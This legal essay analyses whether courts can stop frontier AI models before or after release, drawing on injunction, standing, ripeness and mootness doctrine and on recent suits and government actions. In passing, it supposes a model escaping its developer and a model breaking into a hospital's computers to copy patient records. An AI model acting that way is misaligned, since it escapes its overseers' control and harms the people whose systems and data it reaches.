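### How courts stop feared harms

The oldest answer comes from the law of injunctions, where English judges developed the quia timet suit and applied it strictly. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a manufacturer was piling chemical waste beside a river, and a paper maker downstream feared it would eventually leak into the water his mill used. The judge required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage, and considered whether the paper maker could still protect himself if he had to sue later. The paper maker lost because nothing had leaked and the manufacturer might still find a way to make the waste harmless, but the judge left him free to sue again.

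The last consideration is especially relevant to a frontier model. The paper maker could watch the river and return to court at the first sign of a leak. A plaintiff who learns of a dangerous model when the developer publishes its weights can also return to court, but other people will already have copies.

In American law, quia timet suits are often claims for anticipatory nuisance. A nuisance is a substantial interference with other people's use of their land (private nuisance) or with the health, safety or comfort of the public (public nuisance), and a court can sometimes forbid one before it starts. In one of the best-known examples, *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court closed a hazardous-waste landfill to prevent a future disaster.

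SCA operated the landfill on 130 acres, most of them inside a village in southern Illinois. It buried cyanide, arsenic, mercury, pesticides and PCBs (toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment), mostly in steel drums, in trenches about 15 feet deep. An abandoned coal mine was under the site. The state environmental agency had granted permits for the landfill and then for individual deliveries, 185 of them by the first day of trial. The village sued in April 1977, soon after operations began, and the county and the state attorney general brought similar claims.

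The trial lasted 104 days. A mining engineer, Nolan Augenbaugh, testified that the ground above the mine would sink and crack, allowing water to enter the trenches and chemicals to escape. He had already found cracks on a farm about half a mile away. When he poured dye into one, it reached a trench ten feet away within 25 minutes. Soil tests by SCA's experts indicated that liquids could pass through the ground more easily than the company had first estimated. Other witnesses warned that the buried chemicals might react with one another and cause fires, explosions or poisonous gas.

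SCA's experts disputed nearly all of this, and the company argued that the lower courts had considered only how bad the harm would be, not how likely it was. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that likelihood matters and adopted a rule from a leading torts treatise. Under that rule, a court may forbid an activity if it is "highly probable" that it will lead to a nuisance, but should leave the plaintiff to sue afterwards if the possibility is "merely uncertain or contingent". The court found that the landfill met this standard and ordered SCA to dig up the waste and restore the land.

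The court did not insist on much precision in applying the "highly probable" standard. Arthur Zahalsky, the biochemist who predicted an explosion, could not say when it would happen or how large it would be, and could not write out its chemical formula. He and a colleague conceded that the reactions were not certain, only "entirely possible". The court accepted their evidence because they named specific chemicals in the trenches, some of which could catch fire below 80 degrees Fahrenheit, and explained how air could reach them. The case also did not depend on the explosion, because the court had several separate routes to contamination to consider.

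A plaintiff suing over a frontier model could use this part of the decision. Someone who fears that a model will help criminals attack hospitals cannot name the hospital or the date, and *Wilsonville* suggests that a court might not require either. The court would still expect evidence comparable to the trench records and the dye, such as test results showing that the model can break into similar systems and that its safeguards fail. Before release, the developer holds most of that evidence. A plaintiff could demand it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, but only if the judge did not dismiss the case first.

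*Wilsonville* is weaker support for a suit before release for two reasons. First, the landfill was already open, and SCA did not deny that spills, dust and odors from it were disturbing the neighbors. The court treated the site as a present nuisance and wrote that "only the damage" was prospective. Second, the remedy was still possible when the court ruled, four years after the village sued, because the drums were still in the ground and SCA admitted that it could remove them.

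The decision is more encouraging for plaintiffs on the question of official approval. SCA argued that the courts should have deferred to the state's permits, but the environmental agency had relied on SCA's data, which were proved inaccurate at trial. A developer that defends a release by citing a regulator's review could face the same objection if the regulator saw only the developer's own tests.

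Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the majority's standard was too strict for very dangerous activities. He proposed that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it should have to be before a court can step in. Otherwise, he warned, an extremely hazardous activity could continue until a whole community was on the brink of disaster. People who fear catastrophe from AI would find Ryan's sliding scale much easier to satisfy than the majority's rule. But a sufficiently terrible prediction could then justify stopping almost anything, so a judge would still have to require some minimum of evidence. Ryan's concurrence also does not bind other courts.

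Illinois judges have also considered projects that did not yet exist. In 2003 a trial judge temporarily blocked a proposed hog farm because it had a "high probability" of becoming a nuisance, according to the Illinois Appellate Court's opinion in the owners' appeal. The state had given the owners a permit to build. In *Village of Goodfield v. Jamison*, a 1989 Illinois Appellate Court case, by contrast, the trial judge had found that the village failed to prove a planned business would be a nuisance.

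A later dispute over a silica sand mine indicates how much detail a plaintiff needs at the outset. The Illinois State Bar Association reports that the appellate court allowed claims to proceed where the mine's neighbors could cite the company's public agreement with the village, which permitted mining 24 hours a day and daytime blasting five days a week, and on Saturdays if necessary. The court upheld the dismissal of claims that merely asserted irreparable harm. AI developers publish safety policies and sometimes release plans, but a plaintiff would seldom find one specific enough to show that a particular model would cause a particular harm.

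### State courts and the California test

Article III does not bind the state courts where Florida and the four nonprofits sued. The leading case is *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), in which Arizona taxpayers and a teachers' association challenged the state's terms for leasing mineral rights on land it held for the benefit of schools. They would probably have lacked standing in federal court, but Arizona's courts heard the case and ruled for them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, explained that state courts are not bound by federal justiciability rules even when they interpret federal law.

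The Supreme Court could still review the Arizona decision because the decision threatened the mining companies' leases, which gave the companies a concrete injury of their own. Likewise, if a state court ordered an AI developer not to release a model, the order would injure the developer. The developer could then ask the Supreme Court to review any federal question in the case, such as whether the order violated the First Amendment, even if the original plaintiffs could never have sued in federal court.

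California's courts have adopted a ripeness test close to the federal one. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. California Coastal Com.* (Supreme Court of California, 1982), a property-rights group and some coastal landowners challenged guidelines on public access to beaches. The state's coastal commission often refused building permits unless the owner gave the public a right of way. The plaintiffs objected to the policy as a whole and declined the chance to present evidence about how the commission applied it.

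Justice Stanley Mosk quoted the Abbott Laboratories test and found that the plaintiffs failed both parts. Without a particular permit, the court would have to invent examples to rule on. The landowners also did not have to choose immediately between obeying the guidelines and being penalized, since the guidelines would affect them only if they applied to build something and the commission imposed an unlawful condition. Mosk called it "sheer guesswork" to assume the commission would do so. Two other owners had shown that a later suit could work, when a trial court struck down the commission's demand for public access across their beach in return for approving seawall repairs.

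Mosk borrowed a definition from an earlier California case, under which a dispute is ripe when it "has reached, but has not passed, the point" at which the facts are settled enough for a useful decision. This definition excludes suits that come too late as well as those that come too early. He also wrote that ripeness should not stop a court from resolving a concrete dispute if delay would leave lingering uncertainty in the law, especially when there is widespread public interest in the answer.

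That exception is more generous than the federal approach in *National Park Hospitality*, where Justice Thomas refused to count legal uncertainty as hardship. A plaintiff could invoke it for a legal question that affects every developer, such as whether releasing a model that failed its own safety tests is an unfair business practice. It would help less with a factual question, such as what an unfinished model will do. The exception also requires a concrete dispute, and in the coastal case strong public interest did not make up for the lack of one.

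### Statutes that mention future conduct

The plaintiffs in both states also rely on consumer-protection statutes that expressly allow orders against future conduct. Section 17203 of California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, which includes any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Section 501.207 of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act similarly lets the state seek an order against a person who has violated the act, is violating it, or is "otherwise likely to violate" it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against OpenAI and its chief executive, relies on that section and on public nuisance.

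These words can change what the judge has to predict. In a nuisance case, the plaintiff must show that the activity will probably hurt people. Under the statutes, the wrong is the business practice, so in some cases the plaintiff may only need to show what the company is going to do. For example, AB 2013 requires a developer to post its training-data summary before it makes a new system available to Californians. Popular AI notes that a legislative committee identified the Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce this requirement. If a company announced a release without a summary, it would be proposing to engage in an unlawful practice, and the judge could say so without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

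The advantage shrinks when the complaint is that releasing the model would itself be unfair. A California judge may decide that by weighing the harm of a practice against its usefulness, which again raises the problem of estimating what an unreleased model will do. The statutes also do not specify how firm a proposal must be or what counts as likely. A dated release announcement would be strong evidence of a proposal, but a company that had only started a training run could answer that it had not yet decided what to do with the resulting model.

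California also limits who can use its law. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors may sue without having lost anything. Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, however, section 17204 has required a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition". The law allows an order against a practice that a company only proposes, but an unreleased model will seldom have caused the loss that a private plaintiff needs in order to sue.

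A nonprofit may be able to avoid this problem. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' organization had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that such spending can count as lost money or property if the practice threatens the organization's existing mission and the spending is separate from the cost of suing. An AI-safety group that had diverted staff to prepare the public for a dangerous model could try the same argument. The developer would reply that the doctors had responded to a policy already in force, while the group had spent money preparing for a harm that had not yet occurred.

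### Removal to federal court

A defendant can sometimes remove a case from state to federal court if the case raises a federal claim or if the two sides are citizens of different states. Florida's complaint tries to prevent removal by disclaiming any federal claim. Florida's suit also does not qualify on the basis of citizenship, because a state is not a citizen of itself for this purpose. Private plaintiffs who sue OpenAI in California state court have a different protection. A defendant generally cannot remove a case on the basis of citizenship if any defendant that has been served is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued, and OpenAI has its principal place of business in San Francisco.

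If a developer removes a case to federal court, Article III applies again. The party that wants to be in federal court must show that the court has jurisdiction, so the developer would have to defend the plaintiff's standing. If it instead argues that the feared injury is too speculative, and the judge agrees, federal law requires the judge to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it. The state statutes' forward-looking wording would not prevent this, because a state legislature cannot expand the power of federal courts.

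Removal can still help a company that wants to release a model soon. Once the company has filed the notice of removal and informed the state court, the state judge must stop work on the case unless a federal judge sends it back. An injunction hearing set for the following week in state court would not take place. The plaintiff could ask the federal judge for emergency relief, but that judge might first have to decide whether the case belonged in federal court.

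## Why do courts call a claim about an unreleased model speculative?

A developer's lawyers can divide the path from an unreleased frontier model to an injury into five steps, much like the chain of contingencies that Justice Scalia described in the Texas schools case. The company must train the model, the model must gain the dangerous ability that the plaintiff fears, its safeguards must fail, it must leave the company through a release or an escape, and it must then harm someone.

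### A chain of uncertain events

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is then only about 33% (0.8⁵). If each step has a 50% chance, the total falls to about 3%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real model.

| Stage | Steps left | Chance of harm at 80% per step | Chance of harm at 50% per step |
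|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 5 | 33% | 3% |
| Trained, with the dangerous ability | 3 | 51% | 13% |
| Safeguards have failed | 2 | 64% | 25% |
| Released or escaped | 1 | 80% | 50% |

The plaintiff fears the same harm at every stage, but the claim ripens as the model advances. A judge could dismiss a suit over a planned model and hear an identical suit a year later, when the harm has become more likely than not, without contradicting herself. But she can act only on what the plaintiff can show. The first two steps happen inside the company, so an outsider who doesn't know the model has passed them can still make only the case described in the top row of the table.

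In practice, the steps also affect one another. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability may strengthen its safeguards or cancel the release, which makes the later steps less likely. But a developer in a hurry may both test its safeguards badly and release too soon, so one failure makes the next more likely. If a court knew only that each of the five events had an 80% chance on its own, the chance of all five could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Lawyers can also change the result by changing the number of steps. If the defense divides the same story into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance, multiplying them gives about 11%.

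### "Certainly impending" and "substantial risk"

Federal judges usually consider how likely a harm is when they decide whether a plaintiff has standing to sue. The strictest version of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which the claimed harm depended on a chain of five uncertain events. In 2008, Congress made it easier for the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, media organizations and human rights groups who spoke to likely targets sued the day the law was enacted. An appeals court let them proceed because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their conversations.

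Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five of the nine justices, held that this was not enough because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". These plaintiffs would be injured only if the government targeted their foreign contacts, used the new law instead of some other method, got approval from a special surveillance court, intercepted the contacts' communications, and picked up the plaintiffs' own words in the process. Alito was reluctant to guess how independent decision-makers would use their judgment. Harm from an unreleased AI model also depends on several such people, including the executive who decides whether to release it and the criminal who might misuse it.

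The plaintiffs in *Clapper* had spent money to keep their conversations private, and they argued that this spending was itself an injury. Alito replied that nobody can "manufacture standing" by spending money to guard against a hypothetical harm. An AI-safety group that relied on its own spending, as the California doctors did, would have to overcome *Clapper* in federal court. The *Clapper* plaintiffs also warned that if they could not sue, nobody could. Alito disagreed, and added that this would be no reason to find standing even if it were true.

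The decision can be read narrowly. The Court said it is especially strict about standing when a plaintiff asks it to declare the actions of another branch of government unconstitutional, and it noted that it had often turned away cases about intelligence and foreign affairs. A suit against a private company does not raise that concern.

The Court had also sometimes accepted less than certainty, as Alito acknowledged in a footnote. A year later, in the *Susan B. Anthony List* case about campaign lies, it said openly that an injury is imminent if it is certainly impending or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. The difference could decide a case about an unreleased model. In the invented example, a judge might well call 51% a substantial risk, but no one would call it certain. The Court has not set a percentage for either standard.

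In the same decision the Court said that standing and ripeness often "boil down to the same question". They do here, because both depend on how likely the feared events are. The Third Circuit took the same approach in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2023). A trade group for gun makers and sellers had challenged a New Jersey law four months after the state passed it, before the attorney general had enforced it against anyone.

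Judge Bibas looked for signs that enforcement was close, such as earlier actions against similar businesses or statements by the attorney general, and found none. He ordered the case dismissed, writing, "Federal courts are not forecasters." By analogy, a plaintiff who fears harm from a new AI model would want to show that the developer's earlier models had caused the same kind of harm, or that their safeguards had failed in the same way.

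Even a claim about a released model can fail the "substantial risk" test. Two news publishers, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for using their articles to train ChatGPT, seeking damages and an injunction. According to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024), Judge Colleen McMahon found no substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles word for word, because its training data came from so many sources that ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat any particular one. A judge would have less evidence about a model still in training than McMahon had about ChatGPT, which was already in use.

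### Courts that accepted small risks

Some plaintiffs have established standing with risks far below 3%. The leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Under a treaty to protect the ozone layer, the United States had agreed to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for critical uses. The council, an environmental group, argued that the agency had exempted too much. It said the extra pesticide would deplete the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet radiation, which would give some of its members skin cancer.

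The Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) records that the court first dismissed the case in March 2006 because it considered the claimed health risks too speculative. In August the court withdrew that ruling. The judges had calculated the risk per year, which made it look trivial, but the EPA's expert then told them that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. An industry expert put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to develop cancer because of the rule, which the court held was enough for standing. NRDC then lost on the merits because the international decisions it wanted to enforce were not binding law in American courts.

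NRDC's case depended on the size of its membership. If each of 500,000 people has a separate 1-in-200,000 chance of getting cancer, the chance that at least one of them will is about 92%. At 1 in 129,000, it is about 98%. A plaintiff worried about AI could point out that a 1% chance of catastrophe is more than a thousand times greater than each member's risk in *NRDC*, but it is far smaller than the chance that at least one member would get cancer.

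If a catastrophe would strike everyone at once, the size of a group doesn't change the chance that at least one member will be injured. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening gives a group of ten and a group of half a million the same 1% chance. The ozone case's arithmetic better suits scattered harms, such as fraud committed with an AI model's help, where a large organization could estimate how many of its members would become victims, though it would still need a reliable figure for the risk. In the ozone case both sides used the same quantitative model, and NRDC's expert could predict more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers from 16.8 million pounds of pesticide. Nobody has a comparably accepted way to convert an AI model's test results into a number of victims.

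The D.C. Circuit also recognized that the appeals courts disagreed about whether any measurable increase in the risk of death or serious illness is enough for standing, and it left that question open. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), it had accepted an increased risk of forest fire, based on evidence of an increase of about 9%. But in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a case about tire-pressure warnings, it required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase taken into account. The consumer group eventually lost for lack of standing.

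The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, was more generous in *Baur v. Veneman* (2003). It let a consumer sue over the risk of mad cow disease from a policy that allowed people to eat meat from cattle too sick to walk. The court reasoned that the more severe a potential harm is, the less likely it has to be to support standing. Justice Ryan had proposed much the same sliding scale for injunctions in the Illinois landfill case.

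Legal scholars have questioned whether judges should set a threshold at all. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, points out that Article III does not specify how probable an injury must be, and that the probability depends on how the injury is described. A person whose data was leaked may never suffer identity theft, but if exposure to the risk counts as the injury, it has already happened. Similarly, a plaintiff near a hospital could describe the injury from an unsafe model as a cyberattack that may never happen, or as a higher risk of one that begins the day the model is released.

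*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* suggests that courts should look to the law the plaintiff is suing under to decide which description counts. It would also largely abolish imminence as a separate standing requirement and leave timing to ripeness, where judges can ask more practical questions. Plaintiffs facing irreversible harm could then rely on hardship. The article acknowledges that its proposal conflicts with some Supreme Court statements, and lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court.

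### Hunt v. OpenAI

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is one of the few federal rulings on fears about AI in general. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, represented himself. In May 2025 he asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering its products and services in the state until it showed it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt described this as a pause, not a permanent ban. Among other things, he wanted the company to restore an earlier promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Before suing, he had spent two years trying to get state legislators to act.

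Hunt brought five claims under Hawaii law, including public nuisance, defective design and failure to warn. In June, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all five. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product.

Judge Jill Otake dismissed the case on September 17, 2025, because Hunt lacked standing. She applied the "certainly impending" standard from *Clapper* and closely examined the wording of the complaint, which alleged that professional jobs "could face" disruption, AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture, and AI "might impact" defense infrastructure. She found these harms too speculative, and too general to count as concrete injuries.

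Hunt also had not shown that the risks would affect him personally, in a way that they would not affect other residents. He relied on his specialized knowledge of AI safety and his long record of advocacy, and cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he said recognized such involvement as a basis for standing. Otake answered that a federal court must apply the stricter federal rule, under which expertise does not give anyone a personal stake. She quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California federal judge told the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" and dismissed their complaint about AI's risks to humanity.

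Otake also doubted that the order would help, because other companies offered comparable AI systems in Hawaii and could keep offering them if OpenAI had to leave. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gas rules that would have dealt with only part of the problem. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had specifically authorized challenges to the EPA's decisions.

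She gave Hunt until October 8 to amend most of his claims because he could "conceivably" describe an injury that met the federal standard. She did not let him revive a claim under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which imposes duties on the state government, not private companies. Hunt filed a new complaint and asked again for an injunction, and on October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported that the company had repeated its two main objections, that the harms were only potential and that an order against OpenAI alone would not prevent them. That appears to be the last step the legal press has reported.

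*Hunt* bears only indirectly on unreleased models. It concerned products that people in Hawaii were already using, and Otake decided it on federal standing, so she never ruled on whether OpenAI's conduct was unlawful or when a suit over a future model would be ripe. A state court might have been more receptive to Hunt's argument about expertise. Otake's point about competitors may also be weaker for a frontier model that no rival can yet match, though it would become stronger again as rivals caught up. Her reasoning about likelihood would apply more strongly to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

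### Developers' own warnings

Plaintiffs have a good reply to the charge of speculation, which is that the people building these systems say they are dangerous. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* notes that executives' warnings raise the obvious question of whether anyone can sue before the disaster they describe. Hunt's article quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark, which Hunt concedes was probably a joke, that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world. It also cites a 2023 statement, signed by Altman, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

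Developers' admissions about the risks of their models carry weight because developers know more about those models than anyone else and have commercial reasons to play down the danger. A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it as evidence. Courts have relied on defendants' admissions about risk before. In the mad cow case, the Second Circuit gave weight to government studies that supported part of the consumer's account, and in the ozone case, the D.C. Circuit changed its mind after hearing from the EPA's expert.

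However, Hunt described the warnings at length in his complaint and still lost. OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries some risk, but most public warnings are about advanced AI across the whole industry, over an unspecified period. They support the claim that some model may someday cause a disaster, while a court has to decide whether this defendant's model will harm this plaintiff soon. An executive's guess also lacks the shared calculations behind the cancer figures. A statement that a named model had passed a dangerous threshold in testing would be much better evidence, because it would establish one step in the chain.

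Even when someone has announced a specific plan, a court may find the planned event too uncertain to rule on. Hawaii's governor said on television that the state planned to sue the oil industry, and two days later the U.S. government sued Hawaii. Legal Reader reports that Judge Helen Gillmor, of the federal court that heard Hunt's case, rejected the government's suit because it depended on "multiple layers of unpredictable future events." A judge can predict much less from a warning that AI could end badly than from the governor's announcement.

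A plaintiff with better evidence that harm is likely would still have to show a personal injury. If a developer admitted to a high risk of catastrophe, the danger would be more credible, but the plaintiff would share it with everyone else, and federal courts do not hear grievances that belong to the public at large. This objection is serious for the harms Hunt described, such as damage to Hawaii's economy or democracy, but less convincing for bodily harm. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court observed that a mass tort can injure many people and still injure each of them individually. Similarly, NRDC's members could sue over ozone loss even though it affects everyone.

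A plaintiff who feared dying in an AI catastrophe could argue that the injury was personal, however many others would die. The plaintiff would still have to show that the harm was likely enough, which people who sued over fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth failed to do. If courts treated developers' warnings as strong evidence against them, company lawyers would have a reason to discourage such warnings, and the public would learn less about the risks.

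## What can a court still do after a model is released?

A plaintiff who waits until a model is released has better evidence, but the court may no longer be able to do much. How much it can do depends first on whether the developer hosts the model or has published its weights.

### Hosted models

Anthropic shut down two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. The models had launched three days earlier (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

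Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It thought the flaw was minor and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people."

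The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day, and the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

The episode shows that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but not that a judge would order a shutdown. The Commerce Department relied on national security powers, and Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the concern. A private plaintiff would instead have to meet the usual requirements for an injunction.

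The balance of harms also changes at release. An order against an unreleased model mainly harms the developer, while an order against Fable 5 would also have harmed businesses that had built it into their own software. A judge could therefore be more reluctant to act after release, even with better evidence.

A court might be more willing to issue a narrower order. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A court could impose a similar limit, or require the developer to disable one dangerous ability. Either order would reduce future misuse, but it would not undo what customers had already done with the model. The developer could also keep using the model internally unless the order covered that too.

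### Downloadable weights

Websites such as Hugging Face can take down a model's weights, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that determined people can still find copies stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

People begin copying a model as soon as its weights are released. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 models in January 2025. A Hugging Face user who posts as fdaudens reported 540,000 downloads of the eight original models in the first seven days. At that average rate, the models would have been downloaded about 77,000 times by the time a judge issued a temporary restraining order 24 hours after the release.

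In the same week, other people built more than 550 new models from DeepSeek's originals, and users downloaded the new models 2.5 million times. About two weeks after the release, fdaudens counted 2 million downloads of the originals and more than 6 million downloads of over 800 derived models. A federal injunction against DeepSeek would generally bind only the company, its agents, and people who knowingly acted with it, so it would not reach most of the people who made or downloaded these models.

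Anyone with a single copy of an open-weight model can upload it again, so the exact number of copies matters little to a court. Downloads are an imperfect measure of that number. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of leading open-weight language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. They warn that automated systems inflate the figures by fetching the same files repeatedly. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it on its own computers counts only once, and the figures leave out other download sites.

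In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which had been available only to approved applicants. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta at first tried to take down the copies as they spread, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

A court could still order a developer to remove its official copies, stop publishing updates and warn users. How much that would help depends on the harm. If the plaintiff fears thousands of small frauds, keeping the model from casual users might spare many victims. But the order would do little to stop one skilled group from making a pathogen, because that group is likely to find a copy.

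### Harm that has already happened

No court order can reverse what happened if a model has taught someone how to make a weapon or has broken into a hospital's computers. A federal court must dismiss a case as moot once it can no longer give the plaintiff any effective relief, but the Supreme Court has accepted quite modest relief as enough to avoid mootness.

In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted two recordings of conversations between Church officials and their lawyers. A state court clerk was holding the tapes, and a federal judge ordered him to comply with the agency's summons. The Church appealed but could not get the order suspended, so the IRS received copies while the appeal was pending. The appeals court then dismissed the case as moot.

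The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens conceded that no court could take back what the agents had learned from the tapes. But a court could order the government to return or destroy its copies, and this "partial remedy" was enough to keep the case from being moot. The Court repeated in *Calderon v. Moore* (1996) that a remedy does not have to be fully satisfactory.

By this standard, a pending suit over a released model would seldom be moot. The court could order the developer to switch off a hosted model or, if the weights were published, to take down the official copy. If the model had copied a hospital's patient records in a break-in, the court could order the developer to delete them, and the hospital could also claim damages.

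The tapes were an easier case than copied weights because the IRS was before the court and the judge could order it to hand over what it had. In a footnote, Stevens considered the Church's request for an order forbidding the IRS to use what it had learned. He noted that such an order was arguably an advisory opinion, since the IRS might never use the information. A plaintiff who asked a court to stop people from using dangerous knowledge learned from a model would face the same objection.

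Even if a case is not moot, a judge may refuse an injunction that would accomplish little. To have standing, anyone who first sues after the weights have spread must also show that the court can remedy the injury. In Hunt's case, Judge Otake doubted that an order against OpenAI would help when competitors offered comparable products. She would have had even more reason for doubt if third parties had been running their own copies of OpenAI's model.

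### When the developer stops voluntarily

A developer facing a lawsuit might voluntarily withdraw the model and then argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The leading decision on that tactic is the Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000). Laidlaw owned a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina and repeatedly discharged more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. Environmental groups sued in June 1992. By August the company was largely complying with the permit, and years later it closed the plant. An appeals court held that the case had become moot.

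Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, rejected that conclusion. A defendant that stops voluntarily has to make it "absolutely clear" that nobody could reasonably expect the conduct to resume. Otherwise it could stop, have the suit dismissed and start again. Even closing the plant might not be enough, because Laidlaw had apparently kept its permit. Ginsburg left the lower courts to decide whether the closure had removed the prospect of future violations.

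The Supreme Court applied the same standard to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, had sued over being put on the No Fly List. The government took him off the list in 2016 and later declared that it would not relist him based on "currently available information." All nine justices found this insufficient because it left open what the government would do if Fikre acted similarly in the future. They stressed that their ruling was provisional, since new facts might emerge as the case went on. Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre* notes that the Fourth Circuit revived another No Fly List suit in August 2025, citing a Supreme Court ruling on the point.

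A cautious developer might make a declaration like the government's. A company that withdraws a model because of "current safety evidence" is free to restore it when the evidence changes. A sworn promise never to offer the model again, with proof that the company had deleted the weights, would be much more persuasive. Although Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 was not voluntary, it shows why a judge should be careful. The company said from the start that it was working to restore access, and it did so in less than three weeks.

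### Is a new model a new dispute?

Developers also replace their models faster than courts decide cases, so a suit over one model could easily outlast the model. OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5.6 to selected customers in late June 2026, and in September it decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

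Replacing a model does not automatically make a suit over it moot, because developers often keep older models available. Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was shut off. But if the developer has permanently retired the model and nobody else has the weights, an order against that model may be useless. The plaintiff would then need the exception to mootness for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review."

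The exception applies only when a dispute ends too quickly for courts to finish reviewing it and the same plaintiff is reasonably likely to face the same treatment again. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016). Kingdomware, a small business owned by a disabled veteran, argued that the Department of Veterans Affairs had broken a law requiring it to favor veteran-owned firms when at least two could do the work at a fair price. The main contract in dispute, for an emergency notification service at four medical centers, ran from February 2012 to May 2013. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, no court could stop that work or reopen the bidding.

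The justices unanimously held that *Kingdomware* could proceed. The contracts had lasted less than two years, which was too short for full judicial review, and the justices thought it reasonable to expect the department to refuse to apply the rule to a future Kingdomware bid (SCOTUSblog, *Kingdomware Technologies Inc. v. United States*). In a later contracting case, the Federal Circuit (2021) called it "unrealistic, if not impossible" to complete every stage of review within 100 days, the longest that dispute could last. A model that its developer replaces after a few months should therefore easily meet the time requirement.

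It is much harder to say whether the next model would involve the same dispute. In the plaintiff's favor, Kingdomware's future contracts would also have differed from the old ones in price, services and location. The important similarity was that the same department would refuse to apply the same rule to the same company. The Justice Department's *Supplemental Brief for the United States* (2015) accepted that the controversy would remain alive as long as Kingdomware kept competing for the department's contracts. By analogy, a developer that releases every model without independent testing repeats the same refusal each time, even if the models differ. If courts treated each release as a new dispute, a developer could avoid a ruling indefinitely by keeping to its release schedule.

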